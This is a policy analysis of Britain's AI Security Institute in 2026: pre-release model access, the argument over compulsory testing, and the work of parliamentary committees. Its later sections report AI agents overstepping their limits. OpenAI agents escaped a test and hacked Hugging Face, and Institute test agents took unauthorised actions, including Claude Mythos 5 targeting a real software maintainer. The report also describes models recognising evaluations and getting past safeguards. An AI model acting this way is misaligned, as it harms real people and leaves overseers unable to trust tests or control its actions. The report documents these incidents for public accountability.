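Mythos 5.1 is the only model that the Institute is known to have missed, but it is unclear whether it also missed three others. On 22 September, two days before Politico's story, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) links these launches to the White House request, and its subheading refers to a second refusal by Anthropic within a month. But the headline uses only the word "could", and neither company confirmed anything to Kelly.

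| Model | Release in 2026 | Did the Institute test it before release? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Yes |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Start of September | No, Anthropic did not submit it |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Unclear |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | November | Yes |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | Tested, but the timing is unclear |

It is also unclear whether the Institute tested any of the September models after their release. Neither Stan nor Reuters mentions Anthropic giving the Institute access to Mythos 5.1 after the White House withdrew its objection.

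The best evidence that access resumed is the Institute's testing of Claude Mythos 5.2. The Institute tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the Institute's monitoring research. Anthropic had withheld the previous Mythos model but shared this one in a form that the public would never get.

The evidence for OpenAI is weaker. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports tests of both models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. The abstract gives no test dates, and GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for almost three months when the paper was published on 1 December.

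The monitoring research also included a model that the Institute identified only by the code name DERWENT. The Institute did not disclose which company made it.

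## The argument in 2026: should testing be compulsory, and should the state do it?

By mid-October 2026 the Institute had regained early access to models, but on the same terms as before. Parliament could, at least in theory, change those terms for developers, and the governing Labour Party had promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" in its 2024 election manifesto (Rough 2026, *AI safety*, House of Commons Library briefing).

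Labour's original AI bill would have required companies to give their models to the Institute for testing. Ministers kept delaying it because they feared a backlash from the new American administration, according to Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months*. Tech Monitor's *UK defers AI regulation bill* reported that they then delayed it again in favour of a broader bill that would also cover copyright. By December 2025 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, had all but confirmed that there would be no AI bill, according to Influence's *December AI policy update* (2025). Keir Starmer left office in 2026 without introducing one.

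### Why ministers prefer voluntary access

Narayan, the AI minister, defended the existing system to MPs on 8 July 2026 and asked them to judge it by results, in the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). As far as he knew, no country outside the United States saw models before release because a statute required it. He said Britain was also the only country outside the United States that could test closed models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, which he attributed to the expertise the state had built up. He did not rule out a statutory footing, but he saw no reason to replace a method that was working with one that might not.

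The facts in July gave this argument reasonable support. Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat MP, had opened by claiming that the Institute was "not testing any of these models", which was wrong. Narayan replied that it had evaluated all the core recent models from the three companies. Maynard then made the better point that some of the testing was limited. He said the Institute had been unable to verify the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and had only interim results from a compressed testing window for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Narayan disputed this and offered the committee more detail.

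Narayan also called Britain's access "very tenuous", and within three months Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it and the White House had asked developers to hold models back. A British law might not have helped. If the law required a company to share a model with the British government and the US government asked it not to, the company could not comply with both, and the US government has more power over it.

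In the autumn Narayan gave a stranger reason for not legislating. He told an audience at the Labour conference that Britain had already in effect banned superintelligence, because it lacked the infrastructure to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model. He therefore would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a lawyer quoted in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), thought Narayan was overstating the law, and noted that copyright owners generally enforce their rights through civil claims. In any case, the models the Institute tests mostly come from American companies, and a ban on building models in Britain, even if one existed, would not cover those built abroad.

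Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, argued differently on the BBC on 6 December, saying the difficulty would come if Britain took a legal step "and as a result of that, lost access to the frontier models". *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he specifically opposed a legal duty to have models independently tested before release. He also said it was "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks go away, according to *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026).

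The debate tends to confuse two kinds of access, and Britain could have either without the other. Narayan was defending the Institute's access to models before release. Reynolds seems to have been worried mainly about whether British businesses and public services could use the models afterwards.

*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK, and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. The EU has a general AI law and Britain does not, so the gap of four percentage points is a first guess at the share of releases that such a law might delay or prevent. It is only a guess, because the EU's law differs from a duty to submit models to a government tester, other European rules may explain some of the delays, and the count gives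 minor and major models the same weight.

Britain has also lost access to models despite having no AI law of its own. In June 2026 the American government's export controls led Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and a British minister confirmed to the House of Lords that the models were unavailable worldwide.

### What the MPs want

The Commons committee that questioned Narayan, by then renamed the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, opened a longer inquiry in October. It heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees, then four developers, then the Institute and senior officials, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

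It published its first report on 18 November. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praises the Institute's work as "invaluable" but identifies ten gaps in the British framework. Three of them bear directly on testing:

- **Model access:** the state has no statutory power to obtain a model.
- **Verification:** nobody independent has to check a developer's claims about safety.
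- **Power to stop:** the government cannot restrict or halt a model's deployment.

Labour MPs hold seven of the committee's eleven seats, so Labour ministers cannot dismiss its criticism as opposition politics. Its main complaint is that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access, disclosure of incidents, or "action when public and company safety assessments differ". The committee wants the government, answerable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept.

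The committee does not think a testing law would be enough. It suggests combining targeted rules with a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for the public, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. This programme is much larger than the bill Labour had shelved, and ministers could reject most of it and still accept a duty to submit models for testing.

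### Could Britain enforce a duty on American companies?

The committee concedes that most of the leading developers are based in the United States and China, beyond British jurisdiction. Its chair, Liam Byrne, nevertheless argues that Parliament can set the terms for AI sold in Britain, Constantin reports. Britain can bar a company from selling an untested model to British customers and fine the company's British business if it does, much as countries regulate imported cars and medicines. Google would find this hardest to avoid, since Google DeepMind is based in London.

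The threat works only on a company that would rather take the test than lose British customers. It hardly works on a developer that publishes its model's weights, because people in Britain can download them whether or not anyone sells the model there. When Maynard pointed out that Britain could not stop the release of American models, Narayan agreed and added that it could not stop very capable Chinese models either.

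That is a good argument against relying on a British power to halt releases, but a weaker one against compulsory testing. A test can still help the people who defend hospitals and banks, even if the model goes on sale the next day.

A sales ban could also backfire. If a developer withheld a cyber model from Britain rather than submit it for testing, attackers abroad could still use the model against British targets, but British defenders could not use it to protect them. This is the best reason to take Reynolds's warning seriously. It suggests that a fine, or a duty to explain the omission publicly, would be a safer penalty for a late or missing test than an automatic ban.

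Reynolds's claim that no single country could pass such a law is also hard to reconcile with the amendment his own government tabled to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on 19 October. According to Smith, who opposes it, the amendment would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms, require them to test their models, and impose sanctions if they refused. An AI developer could be covered as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company used its model.

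Ministers' narrower stated purpose was to understand how AI cyber incidents happen and stop them from recurring, with detailed rules to follow after consultation, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Even so, the government evidently thinks it has some leverage over foreign AI suppliers, since it has drafted sanctions for them. But the amendment concerns essential services and does not create a general duty to submit every frontier model for testing before release.

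Ministers prefer an international agreement, and Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek common standards on transparency and independent verification, called the Manchester Compact, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). An agreement that included the United States would remove the conflict between London and Washington, which no British law can do. It would also need the consent of the US government, which had recently tried to move ahead of Britain in the queue to test models.

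### Mythos 5 and Fable 5: access without authority

The release of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 shows why access to a model and authority over its release should be considered separately. The two models are closely related, and one peer described Fable as Mythos with guardrails. The Institute tested both before Anthropic released them, so the voluntary system did what ministers had said it would.

On 16 June 2026, a peer told the House of Lords that the Institute had found ways round the models' safeguards before the launch, including weaknesses that could let a user extract instructions for making dangerous substances (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The peer said Anthropic had released the model "regardless", and asked the minister to accept that voluntary cooperation was "wholly insufficient" for models this capable and to give the Institute a statutory power to delay or prevent a launch.

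The minister replied that the Institute had tested both models and that the government had worked with the National Cyber Security Centre to advise companies and regulators on their defences. She said basic precautions would make many of the new capabilities less effective. She also said that each sector's regulators were best placed to know the risks in their own fields, but did not say whether the Institute should be able to delay a release.

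Her answer on sector regulators does not address the release decision. A financial regulator can tell banks how to use Fable 5, and a health regulator can tell hospitals, but neither decides whether Anthropic should release it to everyone at once.

The peer's case also has a weakness, because a way round a model's safeguards is not in itself a good reason to block the model. The Institute had found serious weaknesses in Claude's safeguards in 2024 and said that other companies' models had them too, so a regulator that halted every model with a known weakness might halt nearly all of them. The regulator would need to know how much skill an attack takes, how much harm it could lead to and whether the developer has since fixed the weakness. Nobody in the Lords exchange said what Anthropic had changed between the Institute's findings and the launch. A power to stop releases would therefore need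 a threshold, and the MPs list Britain's failure to define one as the first gap.

Compulsory access would have made little difference to the outcome here, except perhaps by giving the Institute more time. It might have been decisive for Mythos 5.1, which the Institute never saw before its release.

Only the US government stopped Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to one peer, it gave Anthropic less than 90 minutes to cut off non-US citizens. Another peer defended the decision, saying it was a response to security flaws and was made under existing law. By October, Narayan was telling developers that "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system", in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). He also promised to legislate "wherever necessary", but he could still only ask developers to hold back a release.

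### The case for a state tester, and for others

Even if testing became compulsory, a body other than the Institute could do it. The state's main advantage is in security work. Narayan told MPs that the Institute passes what it learns to the national security agencies and the National Cyber Security Centre, which can use it to protect critical infrastructure. The Institute's staff can also work with people who hold secret knowledge about weapons. Because the Institute has no model to sell, the "own homework" objection does not apply.

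The AI Security Institute belongs to a government that courts AI companies and wants good relations with the United States, and both aims could influence what the government publishes.

Business Quarter reports that Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, called in December for developers to let independent researchers examine advanced models before release, and compared this with safety assessment in aviation and pharmaceuticals. She wanted early testing because "Released models cannot be recalled", as quoted by Constantin (2026) in *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines*.

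Metreweli also contrasted the Institute's £80 million a year with more than £2 trillion of annual AI spending worldwide, a ratio of about 1 to 25,000. One tester does not need to match the world's spending on AI, but the Institute has already had to choose which models to test and how deeply, and more testers would run more tests. Non-profits such as METR could also repeat one another's work, and a diplomatic dispute might not interrupt it.

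Outside testers also depend on developers. A non-profit needs the developer's permission to see an unreleased model, and a commercial firm usually needs the developer's fee as well. A firm that often reports bad news may struggle to find clients, a familiar worry about company auditors. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, criticised the reliance on voluntary evaluations in 2024, and its criticism applies equally to private testers who work by invitation.

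Accreditation could help. The state would set standards for testing firms and could withdraw accreditation from lax ones, while developers paid for the tests. The government has promised to support "AI verification", which means checking developers' claims about how they built and tested a system, and the MPs think it could become an export industry. But officials would have to know enough to spot a poor test, and most officials with that knowledge work at the Institute. Accredited firms could take over routine tests, leaving the Institute to concentrate on those that need security expertise.

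Enforcement may belong with a separate regulator. At present, developers can tell the Institute's researchers about a weakness without giving evidence to a body that might fine them. If the Institute became the regulator, developers might share only what the law required. A separate regulator could consider the Institute's findings and the developer's reply before deciding, and the Institute's scientists would not have to defend their own results in an appeal. However, it would be another public body that has to hire scarce experts.

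The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for a new body in September 2026. It wanted one "with teeth" to regulate the whole AI supply chain (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). The committee complained that no single body coordinates AI regulation, and its concerns were discrimination, privacy and redress (Joint Committee on Human Rights, 2026, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*). These are some of the subjects the Institute gave up when it was renamed. A regulator of that kind would not necessarily know how to act on a report about a model's hacking skills.

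Writing in November, Cavanaugh and Camilleri wanted British assurance to extend beyond pre-release testing. An incident the following July supports their view. OpenAI's agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked the AI hosting platform Hugging Face. Because this happened during the company's own evaluation, a government test scheduled for the weeks before release could have come too late. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, later asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

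### The Institute's own accident

The Institute also had an accident that month. Narayan (2026) listed it alongside those at OpenAI and Anthropic in *Artificial intelligence update*, his report to Parliament on 7 September. He said that in all of these incidents, people had given an AI agent a task and left it to work for hours or days with little or no supervision, and the agent had then done things its operators did not intend.

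When the Institute tested cyber abilities, agents took 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of 122 runs (about 8%), and some of these actions reached real people and systems. In one test, Claude Mythos 5, running with internet access and without its cyber safeguards, targeted a real software project and its maintainer. The Institute said that no harm resulted. The incident led it to pause its riskiest cyber tests and tighten its controls.

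Live monitoring, one of the new controls, is a fairly basic precaution for an agent with its safeguards off, and it is surprising that the Institute added it only after the accident. But the episode does not show that companies would be safer testers, since OpenAI lost control of its agents in the same month. It strengthens the case for requiring all testers to meet a containment standard. A law that required developers to hand over models without safeguards would give more people access to dangerous systems, and it would be odd for such a law to bind developers but let testers set their own rules.

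A state tester is also supposed to be more accountable to the public. MPs have complained about delay in getting a meeting with the Institute, although it gave evidence to Byrne's committee in October.

### When the model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be under test, is a problem for every tester. If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, the result is weak evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, the Institute reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The model did not necessarily believe that it was, and the figure does not measure how often the suspicion changed what it did. Still, testers can no longer assume that a model treats a test scenario as real.

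But a model may also attack more freely if it thinks nothing is real. The Institute checked for this after its July accident by replaying the scenario and telling the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The rate of attacks did not fall. This is evidence against the reassuring explanation that the model attacked only because it thought the scenario wasn't real, though the model may not have believed what it was told.

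A statute could give the Institute more time, versions of a model without safeguards, and perhaps a view of the model's reasoning. These would help it detect when a model is treating a task as a test, but they could not ensure that the model behaves as it would in ordinary use. Records of ordinary use avoid much of this problem, but developers hold most of them. Mandatory incident reporting, another of the ten gaps on the MPs' list, would require developers to share some of the most important records.
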